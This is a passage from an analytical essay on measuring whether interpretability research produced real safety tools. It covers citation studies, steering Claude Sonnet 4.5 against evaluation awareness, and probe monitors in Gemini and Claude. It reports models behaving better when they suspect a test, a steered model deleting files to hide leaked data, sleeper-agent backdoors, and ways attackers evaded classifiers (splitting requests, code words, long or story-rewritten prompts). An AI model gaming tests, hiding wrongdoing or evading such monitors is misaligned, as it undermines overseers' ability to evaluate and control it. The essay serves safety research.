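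The two percentages differ because of an unusual definition. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if the scientist had tried to find the mechanism behind an effect as well as observe or measure it. A doctor who wanted to know why a patient's blood pressure kept falling could be doing basic research by this definition, even though the aim was very practical. At least a third of their basic papers must have been clinically oriented, since only 41% of all the papers were not. The 41% is therefore the better figure for judging curiosity-driven work, and it shows a much more even split between that work and practical research. The same confusion could easily arise in interpretability, where a researcher may study the mechanism behind a model's refusal of harmful requests because they want to stop people from getting around it.

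Richard Smith reviewed the study in the *British Medical Journal* in 1987 and thought it too weak to support the conclusions drawn from it. He criticised its definition of basic research and how it chose papers, which depended on the judgement of the authors and their consultants and would be hard for others to repeat. A group at Brunel University later tried a more systematic version on the care of newborn babies. It classed between 2% and 21% of the underlying research as basic, compared with 62% in the original study. Newborn care is a different field, so some of the difference may be real, but a result that varies this much is not a safe basis for setting a research budget.

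Smith's point about judgement also applies to deciding why a project began. Comroe and Dripps knew that every paper on their list had turned out to matter. Someone who knows a project's outcome can easily misjudge its motive, seeing a plan behind a lucky discovery or pure curiosity behind an ordinary applied project. The Hindsight teams had a similar difficulty because they relied partly on people's memories of their own work from up to 20 years earlier.

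One remedy is to have people classify each project's origin from what its researchers wrote at the time, without telling the classifiers whether the project led to anything. The sample has to include projects that failed, because otherwise the classifiers would know that every project succeeded. This works less well in a small field, where the classifiers will recognise the famous papers, but it should still help with the less famous ones, which make up most of any representative sample.

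### Following research forwards

The Hindsight report admits that "only successes were studied", but assumes that ways of managing research were less effective if they appeared less often among those successes. This doesn't follow. If a funder supports 90 goal-directed projects and 10 exploratory ones, and one in ten of each kind succeeds, nine of the ten successes will be goal-directed even though neither approach is better.

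The report makes the same mistake about budgets. It suggests that a department interested only in better weapons might spend about 10% as much on mathematics and physical science as on weapons technology, partly because science had produced 9% of the events. But a department that spends little on science will find few scientific events behind its weapons, however productive its scientists are, so backward tracing can't show how often each kind of research succeeds.

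Forward tracing can show how often promising research leads to something useful. In 2003, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Evangelia Ntzani and John Ioannidis published a study of 101 papers from leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983. In each paper, researchers had stated clearly that their finding could lead to a new treatment or a way of preventing disease. By 2002, 27 of the findings had been tested in at least one published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one trial with a positive result. Five had led to a treatment licensed for clinical use, and only one of these was in wide use.

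About 1% of these findings became common treatments in two decades, even though they were published in the best journals by people who expected them to be useful. That is a warning for interpretability, where nearly every paper mentions safety. AI developers could adopt a finding far more quickly, because medicine has long trials and strict licensing, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to adopt most findings.

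The design has its own weakness, because the researchers included only papers whose authors had predicted a medical use. This excluded discoveries that became useful in a way nobody expected, which are the ones defenders of exploration care about most. A forward study comparing the two approaches has to start from all the research in some period, or a random sample of it, including papers with no stated application.

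In 2017, Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat looked for links between patents and more than 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health had awarded between 1980 and 2007. Slightly under 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced a paper that a later patent cited. Most of the links were therefore indirect, and a study that looked only for inventions by the funded scientists would have missed them.

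They also compared basic with applied grants and found no systematic difference in how likely a patent was to cite the resulting research. This is probably the best evidence from any of these studies on whether a project's aim predicts its usefulness, because it includes the grants that led nowhere. But a patent may never become a treatment, and patent applicants and examiners also cite papers for legal reasons, such as to show what was already known. If patents cited basic research more often as general background and applied research more often because an invention needed it, the two could be cited equally often without being equally useful.

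### Citations and claims in AI research

In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues used citations to measure how interpretability had influenced the rest of language research. They started with 9,248 papers from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, then added the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, for a network of 185,384 papers. A classifier trained on titles and abstracts sorted the added papers by subject. The researchers also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

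By these measures, interpretability does well. Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects. Among respondents who worked on something else, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas. Respondents generally agreed that progress in the previous five years would have been slower without it, but still possible. Interpretability researchers rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. They may know its limits better, or they may read more of its ordinary papers while outsiders see only the famous ones.

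The researchers then looked for influence stronger than a passing mention. The search service Semantic Scholar automatically labels some citations as highly influential, and 456 papers cited at least one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers in this way. Over a third of the non-interpretability papers in this group proposed new methods. This is good evidence that some people build things with interpretability research. But the researchers started from the ten most-cited papers, so funders can't use the figure to judge what to expect from a typical one.

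They also defined interpretability broadly enough to include any work aimed at understanding more deeply how a model behaves. One of their examples of influence is that papers proposing new methods for reducing bias cite collections of test sentences for measuring stereotypes. This sort of influence shouldn't count when asking whether findings about model internals led to safety tools, because those collections can be useful to someone who never looks at a model's activations.

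The results were weaker for the most-cited work outside interpretability, where 28 of the top 50 papers had no highly influential link to any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that such work acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them. That seems reasonable, although the other 22 papers did have such a link, and it is hard to tell whether 22 is a lot without the same count for another subject, such as machine translation. The study also leaves out the blog posts and forum articles in which much of mechanistic interpretability appeared, except those that survey respondents mentioned.

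Citations are weak evidence of use. Researchers cite many papers they didn't need. The influential interpretability papers in this study were cited most often as background, and an author can add background citations after the work is finished. Researchers also stop citing the ideas they depend on most. Missile engineers don't cite Newton, and someone who trains a probe today may not cite anyone for the idea that a model's activations contain readable information.

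An earlier finding mattered to a tool if the builders would have made something different, or made it later, without the finding. A citation can show where to look for that influence. Better evidence would be a design choice that makes sense only given the finding, a statement from the builders about what they tried and why, or an experiment in which removing the borrowed part makes the tool work less well. For example, the Gemini team's credit to the 2016 probing paper is a good starting point, but several people could have independently thought of fitting a simple classifier to a list of numbers.

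Researchers' own claims about usefulness are easier to count than dependence, but even less reliable. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argued in *Position* (July 2026) that research on explaining AI models needs clearer goals more than new methods. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three major machine-learning conferences. It answered yes for 76% of the papers when asked whether the paper claimed to demonstrate a concrete downstream impact through experiments, such as finding faults in a model or improving its performance. Only 11% of the papers reported a study with human users.

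The 76% is a count of claims, as the researchers make clear, so it could include a paper whose authors improved a small image classifier once and never used the method again. The researchers also checked only 25 of the language model's answers, chosen at random, by answering the same questions by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). The survey had 20 different questions, so each got little more than one check on average, and the accuracy of the 76% in particular is uncertain.

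Even if the figure is roughly right, it is in tension with the paper's opening claim that explanations rarely influence real work. Both could be true, because improving a model in an experiment is much easier than getting someone to rely on the method afterwards. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. About 44% said the methods had helped them significantly, and 38% had found them difficult to fit into their existing work. However, 44% of respondents said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good, which makes the reported benefits harder to trust.

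## Rules for classing a finding, its origin and its use

Two people can reasonably trace the same safety tool to different research. Fixed rules let readers see where a classification depended on judgement and try a different choice, though they don't remove the need for judgement.

### What counts as a finding

The best unit to trace is a finding, meaning a single result or method. "A model's activations contain readable information about grammar" is a finding, and so is the method for training a sparse autoencoder. Papers are easier to count because they have dates and authors, but a count of papers would partly measure how much people publish, since one paper can report several findings with different outcomes and one method can appear in fifty papers. Teams are a worse unit because a team can change its whole approach, as Google DeepMind's did.

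A workable rule is to count two results as separate findings if a tool builder could use either without the other. Someone who wanted exploration to look good could still split one successful line of exploratory work into five findings and lump five failures into one. Splitting successes and failures in the same way guards against this.

The search can reasonably start around 2015. Earlier work that the findings build on is worth mentioning, but classing it too would extend the search into the history of mathematics.

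### Where a finding came from

So many papers mention safety in their introductions that a mention doesn't show why a project began. Funders and employers are poor guides too, because an AI company can fund research done out of curiosity, and a charity can fund work on a practical tool such as a lie detector. The subject isn't enough either. Two teams might both study how a model represents lies, and both might mention deception in the first line of their papers. One tries ideas until it sees a pattern, and reports how neatly true and false statements separate in the activations. The other starts from coding agents that falsely report passing their tests, and measures how many false reports it catches for a given number of false alarms.

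The coder classes each finding as exploratory, goal-directed or mixed, using three kinds of evidence: what the researchers wrote at the time, how they chose each experiment, and what they measured. A finding is exploratory or goal-directed if most of this evidence points that way, and mixed if the project changed partway through or good evidence supports both classes. We don't use a ten-point scale because few projects leave records detailed enough to tell a four from a six. Using only two classes would hide the hard cases by forcing the coder to label them exploratory or goal-directed.

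When the evidence conflicts, documents from the time should outweigh later recollections, and the experiments should outweigh both. This guards against retellings of successful projects that leave out the false starts. The coder's own hindsight about famous projects can still bias the classification, so the coder should give a reason for each class.

### How far a finding got

Use has four levels, and each requires different evidence. The table includes system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and the tests they ran on it.

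| Level | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | No safety use | A search that turns up none |
| **1** | Shown in an experiment | A published test on a safety problem, with an outcome that matters outside interpretability |
| **2** | Used by a developer or official body on a real model | A system card or official report that names the model and describes what people did |
| **3** | Running in a deployed product | A deployment statement that names the product and the tool's job, or an incident report that shows the tool at work |

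Plans don't count. OpenAI's announcement about Goodfire, for example, is not evidence of level 2 until somebody describes work that Goodfire's researchers have done.

The levels measure adoption, which is easier to check than benefit. One audit at level 2 that stops a dangerous release might do more good than a monitor at level 3 that catches almost nothing. Measuring benefit directly would be better, but developers rarely publish enough to allow it.

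Developers are also usually the only ones who see what they do with their own models. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that Anthropic has used, and most of what outsiders know about that use comes from Anthropic, which built both the tool and the models. If level 2 required independent confirmation, very little would qualify. The more practical rule is to accept a detailed account, record that it has one source, and give it more weight if the developer reports results that make its own work look worse.

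### Dependence and advantage

A finding shares a tool's level only if the tool depended on it. The test for dependence is whether the tool would exist without the finding. The answer can be "yes, at about the same time", "yes, but later or in a worse form", or "no". Parallel work is good evidence, because if three groups had the same idea within a year, no single group was essential to it.

Without this test, credit tends to go to the most famous earlier work. For example, an audit may use sparse autoencoders for one job and a much simpler method for another, and a reader who has heard only of the autoencoders will credit them with both.

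A tool passes the advantage test if it beats a baseline that uses equal resources, including computing, labour and access to the model's internals. Comparing the tool with nothing is too easy a test, and comparing it with a hastily built baseline is not much better. A tool that loses may still be worth running if someone shows that it makes different mistakes from the baseline.

A finding can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a detector might be impossible to build without a discovery about activations but still perform worse than an ordinary text classifier.

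### A worked case: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and evaluation awareness

In September 2025, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had trouble interpreting its own safety tests. Some tests staged situations in which the model could misbehave and expect to get away with it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that the situation looked like a test. Such remarks, or refusals on those grounds, appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated auditor, an AI system that plays out scenarios with the model.

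Outside testers also saw Sonnet 4.5 bring up testing unprompted. It did so 16.6% of the time in scenarios from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. When AISI asked it outright to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably already recognise tests early in its later training, and that this recognition had since become more prominent. Apollo Research, a non-profit that also tested the model, could not rule out that recognising tests partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

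Models that say they are in a test rarely misbehave in it. Discarding those transcripts and scoring the rest would have worked for Anthropic only if the model always said when it suspected a test. Asking the model doesn't help much either. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that a question such as "Does this look like a test?" may itself make the model suspect one. Anthropic's researchers therefore tried to suppress the awareness inside the model to see how it would behave.

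The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. On prompts meant to tempt the model, features for fake or suspicious content were among those whose activity had grown most. They chose four such features and added six they had found less systematically, including one they labelled "Living in a simulation or dream".

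They also made four vectors from pairs of short prompts. For one, they took the model's activations on the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted those on the last token of "The following is a real scenario." They then steered the model away from each of the 14 vectors in turn, at every token, on 100 prompts where the unsteered model mentioned testing more than 80% of the time. As a control, they did the same with ten random features from the autoencoder.

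| Model and treatment | Runs with misbehaviour, out of 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unsteered | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, random features suppressed | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, evaluation-related vectors suppressed | 0–5% for most vectors, 8–9% at most |
| Sonnet 4, unsteered | about 11% |

All 14 vectors made the model talk about testing much less. In one scenario, the model had been leaking a company's techniques to students and learned that a compliance scan might expose this. It could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused. With one vector suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unsteered model had not mentioned a test, which may mean it suspected one without saying so. But the steered model also deleted the files without discussing it, and Anthropic notes that the steering may have damaged its reasoning.

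In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk to other safety researchers, Nanda (2025) used the case as an example of useful interpretability, and his team's essay put the rate of misbehaviour revealed by steering at roughly 8%. That is close to the highest result from 14 vectors, whose strengths the researchers had tuned by trial and error to get a visible effect. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the rate rose from zero to a few percent at most, or one or a few runs, and on a set about financial crime it stayed at zero. The 100 prompts also closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, so the original 0% may partly reflect that training. The safest reading is that the model behaved well on some tests partly because it was aware of being tested.

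#### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also concludes that a vector from one pair of prompts worked best and that features from the sparse autoencoder didn't beat it. The system card supports a weaker version of this claim. In longer audits built on 50 scenarios, it singles out two vectors for raising several kinds of bad behaviour. One was the autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content, and the other came from the fictional-versus-real prompt pair. The researchers also didn't match the vectors' strengths. They scaled all the autoencoder features to one length but let the vectors from prompt pairs keep their different lengths, so a vector might have done better just because it was longer.

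If the two methods performed equally well, the simple one would still be preferable, because writing two sentences takes far less work than training a sparse autoencoder. But in this case the autoencoder also revealed the growing features for fake content without anyone specifying them in advance, which a pair of prompts can't do.

#### Whether the steering itself caused the misbehaviour

The most serious doubt is that the vectors might represent something besides awareness of testing. If one of them also represented ethical behaviour, suppressing it would make the model behave worse even if the model had never suspected a test. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely. The prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, and random features produced no misbehaviour. In unsteered runs of an earlier version of the model, the four features that had grown in training also predicted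 misbehaviour slightly better than chance, which suggests they play some part in its normal behaviour.

The random features were a weaker control than they seem, because they matched the autoencoder's features in length and type but did not match the vectors from prompt pairs. A team at AISI later tried unrelated prompt pairs on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using the method from Anthropic's later audit of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Smith's news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, one pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or the bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led the model to commit blackmail in a staged scenario, while steering towards the top shelf often made it remark that it was in a test, and it did not blackmail anyone. The effect was about as large as that of a vector made to suppress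 awareness of testing.

GLM-5 is a different model, and the team still thought that Anthropic had probably found real gaming of tests. But the team's result means that a neutral-looking sentence pair doesn't guarantee a neutral vector. Anthropic's assumption that it does was one of its two main reasons for dismissing the problem. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a vector derived from a narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly. The researchers built those vectors with the help of fine-tuning, so their result shows that steering can cause misbehaviour but is little evidence of how likely that was in Anthropic's case.

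*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* provides some contrary evidence. It describes a model trained to add type hints (notes about data types in Python code) when it detects a test, but not in real use. Steering made the model act during tests as it would in real use. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so a vector that weakened the model's morals could not explain this result. The method can therefore do what Anthropic wanted, at least on a model built for the purpose.

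#### Use, dependence and advantage

The finding is that suppressing a model's awareness of testing can reveal misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss. It reaches level 2 because the system card names the model and describes the procedure in detail. Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. AISI and Apollo independently confirmed that Sonnet 4.5 talked about being tested, but their published summaries cover only its behaviour. Anthropic is therefore the only source for the steering results, though its account includes unflattering results and doubts about its own method.

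The results have also varied between models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that when Anthropic repeated the steering on Claude Opus 4.5, whose training it had changed, the model talked less about testing but misbehaved about as often as before. This doesn't lower the finding's level, since the developer still used the method on a real model.

The audit depended on a method for steering a model by adding or subtracting a direction, which has its own origin and should be classed separately. The audit didn't need sparse autoencoders, because the prompt pairs worked without them. Without Lindsey's team, someone else would probably have thought of steering against evaluation awareness at about the same time. A paper on probing and steering such awareness had come out in July 2025, and Hua was already working on a similar project when Anthropic published its results. But only people with access to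 Sonnet 4.5's internals could have tried it on that model before release.

Nobody has shown that the method beats the obvious baselines. Anthropic compared its vectors with random features and with earlier models, but not with a well-written prompt or a more realistic test, either of which might have exposed the same misbehaviour. Nanda's team could not think of a method it expected to do better, and argued that realistic tests are hard to produce cheaply because models can recognise text written by another model. That argument is sensible, but nobody has yet run the comparison that would test it.

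### One project with two origins

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents the suppression of evaluation awareness as its worked example of a "focused project", meaning goal-directed work. But by Lindsey's own account, which the essay also reports, the work began with curiosity about what the steering would do. Nanda's team uses the case to teach a way of planning, and doesn't claim that Lindsey's team planned the work that way.

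A coder who read only the worked example would call the project goal-directed, while one who read only Lindsey's account would call it exploratory. The system card is closer to the events than either, and it contains evidence for both. The project looks goal-directed because it was part of an audit before release, the researchers worried that their tests were underestimating bad behaviour, and they measured how often the model misbehaved. However, the audit began partly as an open-ended search for whatever had changed during training, and evaluation awareness became its main subject because of what the researchers found. Several vectors also stopped the model from talking about tests without changing its conduct, so the researchers had to keep experimenting to understand what was happening.

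This project is "mixed" because the researchers found their question through exploration, but they were studying the model with a goal in mind and used that goal to decide what counted as a result.

Findings of mixed origin make any tally less certain. Suppose that 12 findings have reached level 2 or higher, of which five are exploratory, four goal-directed and three mixed. Counting the mixed ones as exploratory gives eight exploratory findings and four goal-directed, while counting them as goal-directed gives five and seven. Splitting them evenly would produce a single number but add no information. It is better to report the range and draw a conclusion only if it holds at both ends.

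The mixed class can also distort success rates. Famous successes attract several accounts of how they began, because both camps want to claim them. Those accounts are likely to conflict, so the project is more likely to be classed as mixed. A failed project usually leaves one paper and no argument about its origin, so it is easier to class as exploratory or goal-directed. Mixed projects could then look unusually successful merely because people wrote more about them, and the other two classes would look less successful than they were.

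## From linear probes to monitors in deployed models

Anthropic used steering against evaluation awareness only to test its models, whereas Google and Anthropic both run probes on the requests people send to public models. The basic probing method can be written in one line of algebra, and turning it into a product mostly meant handling long inputs and keeping costs down.

### How a probe scores a text

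Call the activations for one token at one layer x₁ to x_d, where d is usually several thousand. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

The logistic function then turns z into a value between 0 and 1, which people treat as the probability that the text has the property they are looking for:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

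Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 1.5, 0.5 and −2, with a constant of −0.5. Then z would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and p would be about 0.73. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until p is close to 1 for the harmful examples and close to 0 for the harmless ones. Training doesn't change the language model. The operator picks a threshold, such as 0.9, and the system takes some action when p is above it.

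A prompt has many tokens, so a monitor has to combine their scores. The simplest way is to average them, but this works badly when a short harmful request sits inside a long harmless text. If ten tokens have a z of 5 and the other 990 have a z of −1, the average is −0.94 and p is only 0.28. Taking the highest score instead would catch the request, but then a single misleading token is enough to cause a false alarm, which is more likely in a long prompt.

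Moving averages are a compromise. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, converts each token's score to a probability, then repeatedly averages the newest value with the running average. The highest running average becomes the score for the whole prompt. After a run of zeros, a single token with a value of 1 raises the running average to 0.5, while three in a row raise it to 0.875. Other designs average over a sliding window of tokens or learn how much each token should count.

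### What a cascade costs

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads each conversation and classifies it. This can be accurate, but it is expensive to do for every request. In a cascade, a cheap first stage checks everything and passes only some cases to the expensive second stage. If the first stage costs C₁ per request, the second costs C₂, and the first passes on a fraction f of the traffic, the average cost per request is:

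C = C₁ + f × C₂

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to work this out for two of Anthropic's systems. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the smaller classifier in the first system used about a third of a unit. It checked every request and passed about 10% on to the larger one, for an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per request. In the second system, a probe that used almost no compute passed on 5.5%, for an average of about 0.055 units. That is about an eighth as much compute, which agrees with the saving the paper reports. Most of the saving comes from the first stage, because the smaller classifier accounted for about 77% of the first system's compute.

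The weakness of this design is that an attack the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the probe forwards 95% of attacks to the classifier and the classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches about 86%. Operators therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms, since a false alarm there uses some computing but doesn't block anyone.

### Where the method came from

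In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied what the layers of an image classifier contribute. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations at each layer, using the same labels as the network, and compared the error rates. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed.

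Alain and Bengio attributed this to later layers making the information easier to use, since a layer can't add any information about the photograph that wasn't already in its input. They illustrated the point with a picture of a lion next to the raw code of the image file. The code contains everything in the picture, but a person would need the picture to recognize the lion in time to escape.

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, and took care that the measurements did not affect it. They also pointed out that a researcher could use other labels to find out whether a given part of a model contains information about any chosen factor. A monitor for cyberattack requests applies this idea, though Alain and Bengio were working with photographs and handwritten digits.

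Language researchers used probes heavily over the next few years, mostly to look for grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a probe could score well either by finding grammar in the activations or by memorising which words are usually nouns. To separate the two, they made up a task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label, the same in every sentence. The labels had no connection to grammar, so a probe could do well only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the random one.

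A probe with one extra layer of processing labelled parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy. It also got 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, was just 4.5 points. A plain linear probe got 97.2% on the real task but 71.2% on the random one. Its selectivity of 26 points made it much better evidence about the model, even though the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task. Barez and colleagues describe the same check in their 2026 review.

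Safety researchers face a similar problem, because a probe for dangerous requests might have only memorised alarming words. But an operator may not mind how a monitor works if it catches new attacks without flagging harmless text, since the monitor doesn't have to support a claim about how the model works. Engineers therefore tend to test monitors on kinds of text that were absent from training. The monitors in products would work the same way if nobody had invented control tasks.

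In 2024, Anthropic tried probes on "sleeper agents", models that it had trained to behave well until they saw a trigger and then misbehave. The researchers built the probes from activations on generic pairs of sentences, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other, without using any information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. The resulting detectors had AUROC scores above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case would get a higher score than a randomly chosen good one more than 99% of the time.

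The researchers traced the success to a strong signal in the activations that showed whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour. The signal could be a side effect of training a model to respond to a trigger, in which case a model that developed bad aims in some other way might not have it.

The monitors now in products grew out of probes trained on labelled examples, though researchers also used methods such as contrast-consistent search to look for directions that represent truth without labels. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) took on the easier task of detecting conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. They trained probes on one middle layer of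 Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets.

The probes did about as well as monitors made from medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation. However, when McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. That rate would also produce many false alarms in a popular product, about 10,000 for every million harmless conversations. They concluded that probes were more promising as a first stage. Combining a probe with a language model improved the results even when the language model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes.

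The probes' real performance could be lower, because GPT-4o supplied both the training conversations and the labels, and the researchers dropped the cases it labeled ambiguous. But adding as few as 32 examples from the intended setting noticeably improved the probes, and doing so would take a developer little effort.

### Google's probes and the problem of long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These were mostly ordinary computer code, with a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or before the last block of code. The standard linear probe, which averages over all tokens, missed 99% of these requests. A probe that learned how much weight to give each token still missed 88%.

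Taking the highest token score fixed the misses but not the false alarms. One version caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a design that takes a weighted average of the token scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, without any training on long text.

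They describe their best probes as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model they prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their main measure supports this, with an error of 2.64% for the chosen probe and 2.04% for Flash. That measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which is sensible for a product in which attacks are rare but makes it harder to see some large differences in missed attacks. The probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21%.

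This makes the cascade more attractive than the probe alone. Google's version uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the rest to Flash. With about 8% of cases sent to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars are wide.

Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the deployment of probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. That meets the standard for level 3. But the error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how many real attacks the deployed system stops.

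### Anthropic's probes

Anthropic's earlier safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse used separate classifiers for what the user wrote and what the model answered. Attackers got around them by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in code words. Anthropic then switched to a single classifier that reads the user's messages and the model's answers together. It was harder to evade but cost 50% more, which gave the company a reason to look for something cheaper.

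The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built uses activations from every layer and updates its score while the model is writing. Scoring an exchange before it ends makes training difficult, because each label covers the whole exchange. If two exchanges share the same harmless opening and only one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening, because the same words are labelled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other.

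To deal with this, the researchers first averaged z over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token would matter less. They then weighted each position's training error by e^z, using the averaged z. A position with a score of 3 therefore counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for a confident false alarm. Either change alone improved the probe, and using both worked best.

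When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final decision is based on a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. This combination worked better than two classifiers, again because the probe's mistakes were less like the classifier's than a second classifier's were.

| Anthropic's system | Cost relative to the first system | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
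|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and easy to believe, but the evidence that the new system is also more robust is weaker. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate they would have found between one and two, so chance could easily explain the difference. The new system's refusal rate is well below the 0.38% of Anthropic's original published system, but slightly above the rates of the two systems just before the new one.

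Anthropic measured the refusal rate in a shadow deployment on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. A shadow deployment usually runs a system on real requests without acting on its decisions, so this alone would not quite justify level 3. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 does justify it, because it describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and passes suspicious cases to a trained language model. The probe and the language model together decide whether to block a request. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

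Tests of Fable 5's safeguards gave mixed but mostly encouraging results. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts on a very similar system produced two successes, both on simpler tasks. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had more success, and within hours found a way to get answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a long one.

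These results can't show how much the probe contributed, since the testers attacked the whole system. In a later explanation of the safeguards, Anthropic also wrote that it had widened the "safety margin" for Fable 5, so that the classifiers deliberately block many legitimate security requests. A wider margin would reduce successful attacks with almost any detector.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

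The Japanese technology company Rakuten uses probes for a different purpose, to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents and remove them before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* explains that the two companies run a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main one. A sparse autoencoder turns the small model's activations into features, which a classifier uses to label each token. The companies trained the system on invented messages to avoid training on customers' data.

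The probe achieved an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same small model to find the personal data. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of detections that are correct. The comparison shows that prompting can leave a lot of a model's information unused, but some of the gap is due to training, because only the probe had training examples for this task.

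A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire trained on the same task. It matched the probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire acknowledges this and argues that probes are easier to extend, because a new probe adds little overhead and leaves the existing ones unchanged. That could matter to a company with dozens of rules, but it is an argument about future needs rather than a result.

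The sparse autoencoder helped mainly with the move from invented to real messages, where its features worked much better than raw activations. This surprised Goodfire because Google DeepMind's earlier experiments with such probes had been discouraging. The advantage did not hold on English-only data, and Goodfire suggests that the Japanese text may partly explain why its results differed from DeepMind's.

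### Why deception is harder to test than misuse

All these products detect something people can look for in the text. A security expert can read a request for ransomware and label it harmful. Some requests are ambiguous from the text alone, because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing, but the developer can decide which requests to block and label the examples accordingly.

Deception depends on what a model believes and what it is trying to do. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. A false statement isn't enough, since the model may be wrong. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field doesn't yet have the right ones.

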